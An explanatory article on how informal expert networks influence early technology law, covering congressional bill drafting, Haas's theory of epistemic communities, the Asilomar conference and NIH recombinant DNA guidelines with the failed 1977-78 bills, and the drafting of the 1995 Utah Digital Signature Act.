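# How informal expert networks shape early technology legislation

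## What are informal expert networks, and how do they reach the law?

An informal expert network is a group of specialists who know one another and act together on policy without a legal mandate. When a technology is new, the group's members may be almost the only people who understand it. Legislators who want to regulate it tend to borrow concepts, and sometimes statutory text, from these specialists. This has happened, with very different results, in recombinant DNA research, digital signatures, encryption, the management of Internet names and addresses and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

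In an early example from 1978, the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to regulate recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert pieces of genetic material into organisms such as bacteria. Harvard University, which had a large stake in the work, had hired a lobbyist and drafted its own bill. In *Playing to Win*, an article for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, Chira quoted a congressional aide who called the House text "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Whether the aide was right is hard to establish and depends partly on how Congress produces a bill.

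### Who writes a bill

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but members seldom write one. Sitaraman (2015) concluded in *The Origins of Legislation* that staff draft virtually everything while members act as "decisionmakers". This conclusion draws on Sitaraman's experience as senior counsel to a senator and on surveys of congressional staff.

In a typical office, a legislative assistant, who may cover several unrelated subjects, drafts the bill or receives a draft from someone else. The assistant can then take it to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys draft and edit legislation. The member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Committee staff then revise it. They work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member, so the chair's preferences strongly influence the text. A bill that survives committee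 goes to the full chamber, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

The House drafting office employs about 50 attorneys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. They specialise in particular subjects as well as in drafting, and the office's charter requires it to stay impartial on policy. They can make a provision enforceable and fit it to the rest of the code, but it is mostly not their job to judge whether the provision rests on a sound understanding of microbiology or cryptography.

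Congress accepts that outsiders draft some legislation. The statute on the duties of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, reproduced on GovInfo, includes advice on "drafts of legislation prepared by others". The Library of Congress' *Sources of Legislation* explains that a member who likes a constituent's proposal may introduce it as it stands or redraft it. Another edition of the same official guide, *How Our Laws Are Made*, adds that some organisations have their own legislative drafters. The House office serves only members and committees and refers everyone else to their representative, so an outside drafter has to find a member first.

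How often this happens is uncertain. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters, who attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and 25% to the White House and federal agencies. These figures are staff impressions, not a count of bills, and a first draft may differ greatly from the final law. Sitaraman describes private authorship as frequent but hard to document, because members do not like to admit that an interest group wrote their legislation. The known cases tend to come from journalists, who reported in 2013, for example, that the bank Citigroup had written a bill on swaps, a kind of financial derivative.

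Members have practical reasons to accept outside drafts. They lack the time and personnel for the most complex subjects, and an outside draft takes them less effort than one a committee negotiates line by line. People who helped write a bill can also vouch for it in public, and they find it awkward to oppose later. The drawback, in Sitaraman's analysis, is that the member may not fully understand the expert's draft or may not want what it does.

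In an established field, legislators can ask the agency in charge instead of relying on an informal network. Sitaraman cites a survey in which 78% of agency rule-drafters reported that their agency "always" or "often" gives Congress technical help with bills. A new technology may have no such agency, or one whose staff are still learning the subject. This lack of agency expertise leaves room for informal networks, and it also creates the risk of capture, the steering of public rules towards the interests of those they govern.

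### Haas's epistemic communities

The best-known theory of expert groups in politics comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy coordination, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must share four things:

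1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, an account of what produces the problem and therefore of which policies would relieve it;
3. notions of validity, the criteria by which they decide what counts as knowledge in their field;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

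Haas argued that such communities matter most under uncertainty. Politicians usually know what they want and bargain for it, but when a problem is unfamiliar, they may not know which outcome serves them. A group that can explain causes and consequences can then shape what they want. A crisis often prompts politicians to seek advice. Haas also expected these communities to have more influence where governments regulate a subject for the first time and decision-makers hold no strong prior views, which describes most early technology law fairly well.

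An informal expert network is looser than an epistemic community. Its members know one another and act together, but they may disagree about what causes a problem, or support the same policy for different reasons. Only some of these networks meet Haas's criteria, which also exclude whole professions. Economists in general share methods but not a common goal, whereas Keynesian economists, in Haas's view, could form an epistemic community.

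Experts are hardest to distinguish from a lobby. To tell them apart, Haas proposed that if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would continue. In whaling regulation, for example, he separated the scientists who study whales from whaling industry managers and from the environmentalists who campaigned against whaling.

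The test is hard to apply. By 1978 many biologists were testifying that they had at first exaggerated the dangers of recombinant DNA, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for biomedical research, proposed to relax its safety guidelines. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* quotes the biologist Jonathan King of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who objected that NIH was weakening them "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". The scientists may have been following the evidence, as Haas would predict, or their interest in fewer restrictions, and their conduct fits both explanations. The universities' organisation was just as hard to classify. Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group called "Friends of DNA", which sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative who later registered as a lobbyist.

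A public authority creates an advisory committee, chooses its members and sets its question, as the Cambridge city council did when it appointed a citizens' board to review DNA research in the city. A standards body has a standing membership and a procedure for adopting technical specifications, which firms may follow or ignore. An informal network has no such commission or procedure, so its legitimacy is open to question from the start. These groups overlap. Haas noted that members of epistemic communities gain influence by taking up posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, so the same specialist may write to a senator as a private scientist and also sit on an official panel.

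### Do experts get too much credit?

David Toke argued in *Politics* in May 1999 that Haas overstates experts' influence on what decision-makers want and believe, and understates that of interest groups and social movements. In Toke's reading, environmental campaigners in two of the case studies published with Haas's essay do little more than amplify the scientists. He blamed positivism, roughly the assumption that science provides the truth about the world and that people who have that truth deserve a special hearing.

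Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2000), a reply in the same journal, rejects the diagnosis but accepts a good part of the complaint. She reads Haas as treating expert consensus as what a community has agreed for the time being, by its own tests, and never as final truth. Her example is the campaign against the industrial chemicals called CFCs. Atmospheric scientists united behind the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, and they pressed it on governments before anyone had confirmed it, because the damage might have become irreversible while they waited for proof. She also argues that Haas does not rank experts above interest groups merely by distinguishing between them.

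But Dunlop agreed that Haas had not convincingly explained how experts deal with everyone else in politics. She adopted a suggestion by James Sebenius, a contributor to the same journal issue, that experts begin with a "natural coalition" of people who already share their beliefs and must bargain their way to a "winning coalition". The whale scientists may have done something like this in the 1970s, when their influence was fading and environmentalists were gaining ground.

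The reply answers the charge of positivism well enough, but not Toke's practical point, which matters more for the study of legislation. If scientists and their wealthy employers want the same clause, its passage is weak evidence of the scientists' power. Haas himself accepted that politicians sometimes call in experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that the experts may then only work out the details, though he thought they could still pull the policy in a direction the politicians had not intended.

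Later research has not settled this. Dunlop (2011), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cited Haas's essay and found that few of them checked whether a group held the four kinds of shared belief. Most used the term as a metaphor for any experts who give policy advice. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, also found the literature unclear on which groups qualify. Dunlop's survey also described rivalry among experts. In South African health policy, one researcher identified an epistemic community on AIDS and a "counter-epistemic community" that understood the disease differently and recommended opposite policies. A legislator who hears from only one such group may mistake its view for the state of knowledge.

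### Five routes into law

Informal networks have reached the law, or kept a law from passing, by at least five routes:

- They write rules for themselves and follow them, and legislators conclude that a statute is unnecessary.
- They write a model bill, which is statutory text from outside a legislature for legislatures to copy.
- They publish technical criticism that defeats a bill.
- They run an institution on which other people come to depend, and government later recognises it.
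- They draft with a legislator as an outside sponsor, the Californian term for an organisation that proposes or backs a bill and works on it with the legislator who is its author.

A network can try several of these routes at once or switch between them. In a January 1977 letter (catalogued as Hogness 1977), the biologist David Hogness argued that recombinant DNA research should be governed by the NIH guidelines rather than by federal statute. Lawyers call such guidelines soft law because they steer conduct without binding it as a statute would. A year later, when a statute looked likely, university lobbyists were working on the wording of the bill.

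### How to trace influence

Haas called the method for demonstrating expert influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the group's members, establishes what they believed, and follows their dealings with decision-makers over time. The researcher then looks for credible outcomes that the group's influence ruled out, and tests other explanations for what the decision-makers did. Haas recommended early publications, legislative testimony, speeches and interviews as sources. He also advised comparing countries where the group was active with countries where it was not, and policy before and after its involvement.

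For a bill, the most useful evidence is usually closer to the text. Memos can show who met whom before a draft existed. Successive drafts date each change, so a historian can look for the letter or hearing that came just before it. Testimony and letters record what the experts wanted at a given time. In April 1977, for example, the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) sent Senator Edward Kennedy a letter objecting that his DNA bill had reportedly lost most or all of its preemption provision. Preemption means that the law of a higher level of government overrides state or city law. The letter shows that at least one scientist outside Harvard was asking for it a year before the House bill. When a bill dies, there is no final text to compare, so historians must rely more on the order of events.

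The Harvard bill shows the risk of relying on matching passages alone as evidence. In The Harvard Crimson's *The best Congress money can buy*, the aide goes on to say of the committee, "They capitulated to Harvard's demands." But according to Chira's longer article, Representative Harley Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist for a draft, staff found errors in its procedural language, and Staggers accepted an alternative that Representative Paul Rogers had developed.

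*The Recombinant DNA Act* (Zimmerman 1978), a memo by a member of the House subcommittee's staff, traced the bill to yet another source, informal talks in December with congressional staff and administration officials, including the director of NIH. The memo describes the bill's preemption language as "nearly identical" to that of a 1977 House bill. Two drafts based on the same earlier text will resemble each other even if neither drafter copied from the other.

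Neither witness was neutral. Zimmerman worked for the subcommittee and had some reason to present the bill as its own product, while Harvard's lobbying had irritated many congressional aides, which may have biased the rival account. Even if the words came from elsewhere, Harvard could still have influenced the bill. The university had withdrawn its support when an amendment softened an earlier bill's language on federal standards, and the Rogers alternative restored a strong clause. Matching words would not prove influence either, since a legislator can copy an expert's wording for a policy already chosen. To distinguish these cases, a historian needs a draft that predates the contact between expert and legislator. The closest available is the 1977 House bill, which already had the clause in much the same form, but Zimmerman did not record who first suggested it.

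## How did biologists' own rules take the place of a recombinant DNA law?

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that a scientist makes by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. In the 1970s scientists usually put the new molecule into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and much of the alarm came from this choice of host. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that biologists feared a new gene might make a harmless microbe resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce a toxin or cause cancer. Nobody had seen this happen, and it was hard to say how likely it was without doing the experiments that worried biologists.

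Biologists who wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments wrote the first rules for them. Congress came close to passing a law to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but did not.

### A telephone call and a moratorium

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg's group was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and later to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Berg's student Janet Mertz had described the plan at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop, and Pollack objected to putting such genes into a microbe that grows in people. The fullest account of what followed is Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he was a witness and an interested party.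 By his account Berg consulted colleagues, including virologists at NIH, and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

For two years the worry stayed within the discipline, while the technique became easier. In the spring of 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the result into *E. coli*. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Boyer spoke about this work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings at which researchers review their field. Two members of the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The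 next morning the attendees who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem.

The Academy asked Singer who should lead the study, and she suggested Berg. He chose the other members, and seven scientists met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. At that point they were an informal network of experts. The Academy made them an official committee about a month later because its president, Philip Handler, did not want their report to look like a private letter. Cohen, meanwhile, had learnt that no plasmid specialist had attended, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him and several others to sign the report, which brought the number of signatures to eleven.

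In their July 1974 report, the biologists asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked the director of NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. In effect, they nominated the agency that funded most of their research as their regulator.

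### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg took suggestions but chose the final list himself, almost entirely from people working in the field. No organisation sent a representative. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the end, and a few lawyers came to talk about public policy.

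The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory hazards and how to contain them. They asked speakers to play down the benefits of the research, and David Baltimore of MIT told the opening session that hazards mattered more. Participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, but the conference never formally discussed it. The signers, several of them molecular biologists, doubted that their profession could regulate the work wisely by itself, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Few specialists in infectious disease attended. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience.

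People were already thinking about legislation. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, warned that a panel's strict recommendations might harden into law. On the third evening a lawyer, Roger Dworkin, described how courts might hold laboratories liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Another lawyer, Alexander Capron, later recalled in a fiftieth-anniversary report by Connecticut Public (2025) that the lawyers had told the scientists to take the lead in being careful, or others with less knowledge of the field and less sympathy for it would step in. In Fredrickson's view, the evening strengthened the scientists' resolve to agree on something.

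The organising committee worked through the night on a statement and handed it out on the last morning, with a noon deadline. It mainly proposed that most of the work resume, under precautions that rose with the presumed hazard, and that some experiments wait. Berg wanted to avoid voting paragraph by paragraph, but he took several polls. When he called for a final show of hands, Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. The vote was lopsided, with four or five people against, among them Lederberg and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Some of the support was clearly provisional. Anderson voted in favour, but years later he explained that he had not had time to consider the issues and so could not be wholly negative.

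The new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement, which a handful of scientists had written overnight, as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### The guidelines of June 1976

The advisory committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which went through three versions. When it finished in December, its chairman telephoned Fredrickson, who said he wanted a public hearing. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many people resented this, since the NIH director could issue guidelines to the agency's own grantees without asking anybody. He held the hearing in February 1976, made mostly administrative changes, and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

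The NIH guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from P-1 to P-4, the most secure. Time's *Doomsday* described a P-3 laboratory as having air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air. P-4 was stricter and more expensive. Biological containment meant working with weakened bacteria, plasmids or viruses that could not survive if they escaped. The British biologist Sydney Brenner had pressed this idea at Asilomar, where a group of virus specialists stayed up late to design a safer carrier for foreign DNA. The guidelines set containment levels by type of experiment and prohibited some experiments outright. NIH also had to certify certain carriers before anyone could use them. NIH's official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, stated that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

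The rules were strict, but some people still objected to who had written them. In *Dealing With Experts*, published in the magazine *Science for the People*, Park and Thacher (1977) objected that most members of the committee already used the technique or planned to, and that some of its advisers had commercial interests in it. Fredrickson came to regret that the committee had no experts on infection.

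At first, the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH grants. In September 1976 President Ford ordered federal agencies to coordinate, and the other agencies that funded such research soon agreed to apply the same rules. But the government could enforce the rules only by withholding money, which did not affect companies that paid for their own experiments. Most firms complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a chronology for the Congressional Research Service. The Harvard biologist George Wald pointed out that a university scientist could also avoid the rules by taking private funding.

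Several groups wanted to close this gap by statute. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to Ford in July 1976 asking him to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. In November the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned for regulation, with a covering letter from Burke Zimmerman (1976), then a staff scientist at the Fund. Zimmerman later moved to the staff that was shaping the bill and wrote the House subcommittee memo of 1978.

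Scientists had their own reason to want a federal law, since one with a preemption clause could prevent a patchwork of local rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council had imposed a moratorium on some of the research while its citizens' board deliberated, and other towns were holding hearings. Singer (1977) warned in a letter that March that multiple regulations would follow if local authorities took charge. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, people in Washington were debating that same month what a law would contain and assumed one would pass.

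### Kennedy's bill and the scientists' campaign

Counts of the bills range from 12 to 16, depending on the period. Most of the legislators accepted the substance of the NIH guidelines, which biologists had written. They argued about who would enforce the guidelines and whether towns could add to them. Zimmerman's claim that the sponsors never disagreed about using the guidelines as the safety standards is a little too strong, since Johnson records a proposal to halt all the research until someone had assessed the risks.

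Senator Kennedy introduced S. 1217 on 1 April 1977 as the Carter administration's bill, which followed the recommendations of a committee of federal agencies. He then rewrote it. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) quotes his 1975 complaint that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" in private. His new version of the bill moved authority well away from the scientists.

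*Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields's article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, set out the bill's main provisions. An independent commission of eleven, six of them non-biologists, would set safety standards and license laboratories. The Senate committee did not want the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to do this because NIH, part of the department, financed much of the research. Federal inspectors would visit laboratories. Non-biologists with no connection to the institution would make up a third of each local committee that reviewed projects. Fines could reach $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. State and local governments could still set stricter rules.

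At first few scientists paid attention to the bills. In February 1977 NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. According to Fredrickson, an acrimonious public forum at the National Academy two weeks later ended any remaining indifference. NIH, a federal agency that was itself a party to the dispute, thus contributed to the campaign against the bills.

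In June the annual Gordon Conference, where the public controversy had started four years earlier, produced a letter to Congress with 137 signatures opposing the Kennedy bill, S. 1217. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, then organised more than two dozen scientific groups around a common set of principles. They wanted authority to stay with HEW, whose secretary could change the standards as knowledge grew, and they wanted local committees with strong representation of researchers to do much of the regulating. Halvorson thought the bill gave too much authority to lay people.

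The groups did not oppose every law. In June Representative Paul Rogers had introduced H.R. 7897, a bill whose preemption language reappeared in 1978. Halvorson found that the version Rogers's subcommittee approved followed most of the principles. In the Senate, however, delay suited the groups. One university lobbyist told Fields, "We hope they won't take the bill up so it can fester awhile." Kennedy put off action in September.

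### The universities' turn to ask for a law

By early 1978 the most active lobbyists were asking Congress to pass legislation. Harvard and its partners in "Friends of DNA" wanted uniform national standards, so the university's draft bill would have required federal control over the research and its safety guidelines. A Harvard official told Chira that overlapping federal and local rules wasted scientists' time and might force them to choose a university based on its town's ordinances. Many Harvard professors felt that the Cambridge moratorium had already put them behind. In the spring of 1977, soon after it ended, researchers at the University of California made a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued had the regulations not stopped them.

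Rogers persuaded Harley Staggers, the chair of the full committee, to accept an alternative, H.R. 11192, which they introduced on 28 February 1978. It was much lighter than S. 1217. For two years, the containment and experimental sections of the NIH guidelines would bind everyone, including companies. The secretary of HEW could inspect laboratories, suspend the department's grants, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 or ask a court for an injunction. A study commission with no regulatory powers would consider longer-term policy. A state or town could keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. According to Zimmerman, Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill as the most promising solution so far.

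The full committee approved the bill on 14 March with few changes, but the preemption clause caused a quarrel. In Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, opponents said that Staggers had taken a voice vote and ignored a member's demand for a roll call. A Harvard consultant thought Staggers had not heard the demand. Robert Kerr, an aide to one of the opponents, harshly criticized the procedure and called Harvard's lobbying "reasonably oblivious to the public interest". But he conceded that Staggers held enough proxy votes to win a roll call anyway. A second House committee reported the bill in April.

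The Senate version of March 1978 contained no preemption clause, and Kennedy strongly supported the right of local governments to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Aides told Chira that many influential senators disagreed with Kennedy and that the bill would probably fail without some form of preemption. The White House had opposed preemption and did not want to override the settlement in Cambridge, but by June it was ready to accept a moderate clause.

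In May, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III tried to bypass Congress by asking the HEW secretary, Joseph Califano, to impose the guidelines on everyone under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows regulations to control communicable disease. The department declined and said it preferred new legislation. Its undersecretary, Hale Champion, formerly Harvard's financial vice president, explained in the reply that department lawyers thought the secretary might exceed his authority. Zimmerman had reported earlier that officials believed the section would work legally but would set an undesirable precedent for regulating other activities.

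Neither S. 1217 nor H.R. 11192 reached the floor. In 1980 Stevenson introduced a milder bill that would have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

### Why Congress did not act

Lobbying explains the defeat of the Kennedy commission fairly well. In the spring of 1977 a law looked certain, but by September, after the letters and Halvorson's campaign, the leading Senate bill had stalled. Zimmerman, who had worked on the House side, blamed scientists for misunderstanding administrative law, but he also blamed the bills, which contained so much procedural detail that members overwhelmed them with amendments.

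Disagreement over preemption explains the failure of legislation in 1978 better than lobbying does, because the universities wanted a bill that year and the House committee gave them one they liked. Harvard would not accept a law without a strong preemption clause and Kennedy did not want a law with one, so each side preferred the existing guidelines to the other's bill. Most firms were already complying with the guidelines, which made it easier to let the matter drop. Jealousy within the House may have contributed earlier. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the failure partly to animosity between a committee chair and a subcommittee chair and says that the legislation died in a House committee. That fits Rogers's 1977 bill, but H.R. 11192 got out of committee with both chairs as sponsors.

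The influence of new risk evidence is harder to isolate. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the most cautious voices at Asilomar, sent NIH a long argument for relaxing the guidelines. In June a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on whether K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become an epidemic pathogen, and its participants thought this very unlikely. Fredrickson recalled that legislators' enthusiasm cooled gradually over these two years. But Congress heard about the evidence largely from scientists who were also campaigning against the bills, so the evidence and the campaign reached it together. One small clue is that universities asked for a federal law in 1978 to protect them from city councils. They would have had little reason to do so if they had relied only on the evidence that the danger was slight.

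Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. This lapse in self-regulation came to light that autumn and should have helped the bills' supporters, but it did not revive S. 1217. Spivak and colleagues conjecture that the obvious promise of the science, including human insulin by 1978, outweighed legislators' ethical concerns.

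The controversy did produce some law below the federal level. Maryland and New York passed statutes, and Cambridge, Amherst, Princeton, Berkeley and a few other towns adopted their own rules.

### Loosening the guidelines

The guidelines began to change as the bills lost support. The advisory committee started revising them in January 1977 and published a proposal in September, and NIH held a hearing that December. After HEW clearance and another hearing, the revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments that the committee now considered harmless, reduced containment requirements for others and included a procedure for further revision. Califano also added fourteen members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists, which partly answered the complaint that scientists were regulating themselves.

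NIH soon relaxed its rules further. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. Baltimore and another Asilomar participant, Allan Campbell, proposed in 1981 to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code with no punishments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money instead.

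Pamela Lippe of the environmental group Friends of the Earth told Chira in 1978 that the revision was purely political, an attempt to soften the standards before a law took effect. Jonathan King of MIT said the director had told a meeting that he wanted the changes approved before then. Bernard Talbot, speaking for NIH, denied this and said the proposals had originated a year earlier, before anyone drafted the legislation then pending.

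The dates mostly support Talbot. The committee began its revision a month before the first of the 1977 bills. But even if the revision began for scientific reasons, its deadline could have been political. NIH had a practical reason to finish before a bill passed. H.R. 11192 would have made the current containment rules binding and required formal regulations, with public comment, for any major change. King's allegation, if accurate, fits that motive as well as it fits a plan to stop the bill. The loosened rules took effect only after the Congress considering the bills had ended, so they cannot have stopped the legislation, although the prospect of them may have weakened the case for it. Once they were in place, Fredrickson wrote that attempts at a statute "need not be revived soon".

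Califano also saw an alternative to a new law. When the revised guidelines came out, he took steps to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. The FDA immediately announced plans to propose regulations, but it needed time to build its own expertise. Meanwhile, companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee, which had to decide whether to close its meetings to protect trade secrets. In 1986 the government set up a committee of five agencies to coordinate the regulation of biotechnology. Laboratory research remained under the NIH guidelines, and Congress never passed a law specifically to control it.

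### What the caution cost

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the advisory committee set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. Walters served three terms on the committee and admired Fredrickson, so he was not a neutral judge, and he did not show how he arrived at the estimate. The estimate covers the field as a whole, and some people lost more than others. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis left his own laboratory to work under tighter security at Cold Spring Harbor, and the company Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva while investors still feared a patchwork of American rules.

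Walters thought the main problem between 1976 and 1978 may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines, more than their initial strictness. Fredrickson admitted the omission. NIH had wanted to avoid the formal procedures of a regulatory agency so that it could adjust the rules quickly as evidence came in. Without an agreed procedure, every proposed change led to a new dispute about process, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years.

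## What happened to the digital signature law that experts drafted?

Unlike the biologists, who ended up with their own rules and no statute, a group of lawyers and state officials in Utah wrote a complete statute for a technology that few people had used. A digital signature is a calculation that lets the recipient of an electronic document check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. The governor signed the Utah Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995, and state officials promoted it as a model for other legislatures, several of which copied it. But hardly anyone made contracts with digital signatures, and Utah repealed the act in 2006.

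### Keys, certificates and certification authorities

Digital signatures rely on public key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976. Each user has two mathematically related keys, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she publishes. When a user named Susan signs a document, her software reduces the text to a short string, called a message digest, that would change if anyone altered the text. The software encrypts the digest with her private key and attaches the result to the document. A merchant who receives the document computes the digest again, decrypts the attached one with Susan's public key and compares the two. If they match, someone with Susan's private key signed exactly this text.

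The merchant still cannot be sure that the public key is Susan's, because an impostor could have published one under her name. A certification authority addresses this by checking Susan's identity and issuing a certificate, an electronic document that identifies the key as hers. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key. If someone steals Susan's private key, the authority revokes the certificate, and a careful merchant checks a list of revoked certificates before relying on any signature.

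Digital signatures depend on private keys staying secret. Someone who copies Susan's private key can sign as Susan, and someone who copies the authority's key can issue false certificates in anybody's name. So a statute has to settle who pays for the losses when a key is exposed, as well as whether a digital signature is as legally valid as a handwritten one.

### Who wrote the Utah Act

The Deseret News reported in April 1996 that the push for the law came from the state courts, which needed a secure, approved way to authenticate electronic documents. Parties could already agree by contract to accept digital signatures, but Government Technology reported that this had proved unworkable for the courts. Bankers also wanted a legal framework. An ad hoc group, the Digital Signature Legislative Facilitation Committee, drafted the bill. Alan Asay, who represented the state's Division of Corporations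 and Commercial Code, was the principal drafter.

Most of what is known about the drafting comes from a critic, C. Bradford Biddle, then a law student in San Diego. His *Misplaced Priorities* (1996) draws on Asay's memos, the committee's minutes and e-mails from several participants. On 24 August 1994 Asay recommended strict liability for anyone who lost control of a private key, so that even careful holders would pay for the resulting fraud. Two days later he proposed licensing only lawyers, financial institutions, insurers and title companies (which guarantee the ownership of property) as certification authorities, because others might behave unscrupulously. The 1995 act required only reasonable care of key holders, but it did restrict licences to Utah attorneys, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies.

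The restriction on licences may have been a sincere precaution, but it also reserved a new business for established professions, at least one of which was represented on the committee. In October 1995 a representative of the title industry complained that the financial guaranty the act required of certification authorities might drive title companies out of the market. Asay explained that the percentages in the statute were not based on a track record, because the certification industry did not have one, and suggested halving the amount. The committee voted unanimously to let an administrative rule set the figure. The legislature dropped the restriction in its 1996 amendments, before the state's licensing process was in place.

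Asay also worked as a reporter, or drafter, for the American Bar Association's Information Security Committee, a group of specialists who had spent about three years on a model bill. The committee endorsed the Utah Act "in principle" in November 1994, four months before it became law. In April 1995 Asay wrote in an e-mail that the committee was about to publish the Utah text, with some revisions, as its Model Digital Signature Act.

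The committee never did. A trade newsletter blamed "bureaucratic maneuvering", but members gave Biddle and others a different account. Committee member Peter Weiss said that a majority thought legislation like Utah's was "simply unnecessary". The chair, Michael Baum, mentioned a probable lack of consensus, the committee's other work, and another body's consideration of a model law. Weiss was a critic of such legislation and may have overstated the opposition, but Baum's more diplomatic account also suggests that support was limited.

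The committee published its *Digital Signature Guidelines* instead, as a draft in October 1995 and in final form in August 1996. The guidelines were general principles, a form of soft law, and the committee deliberately left out how carefully people must guard their private keys. Utah's drafters had already answered that question in a statute. According to the minutes of their September 1995 meeting, many states perceived Utah's act as the model act. The drafters decided to amend it to conform with the Bar Association committee's work. Legislators in other states could easily have concluded that the country's specialists agreed on the Utah approach, although many specialists wanted no such law.

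### What the drafters put into law

One of the act's stated purposes was to give legal effect to X.509, a certificate format from the International Telecommunication Union. The format grew out of a standard for telephone directories that an organisation could spread across a network. Under X.509, a certificate ties a named person to a key, and authorities form a hierarchy in which each vouches for those below it. In Utah, the Division of Corporations was at the top and certified licensed authorities, which certified the public.

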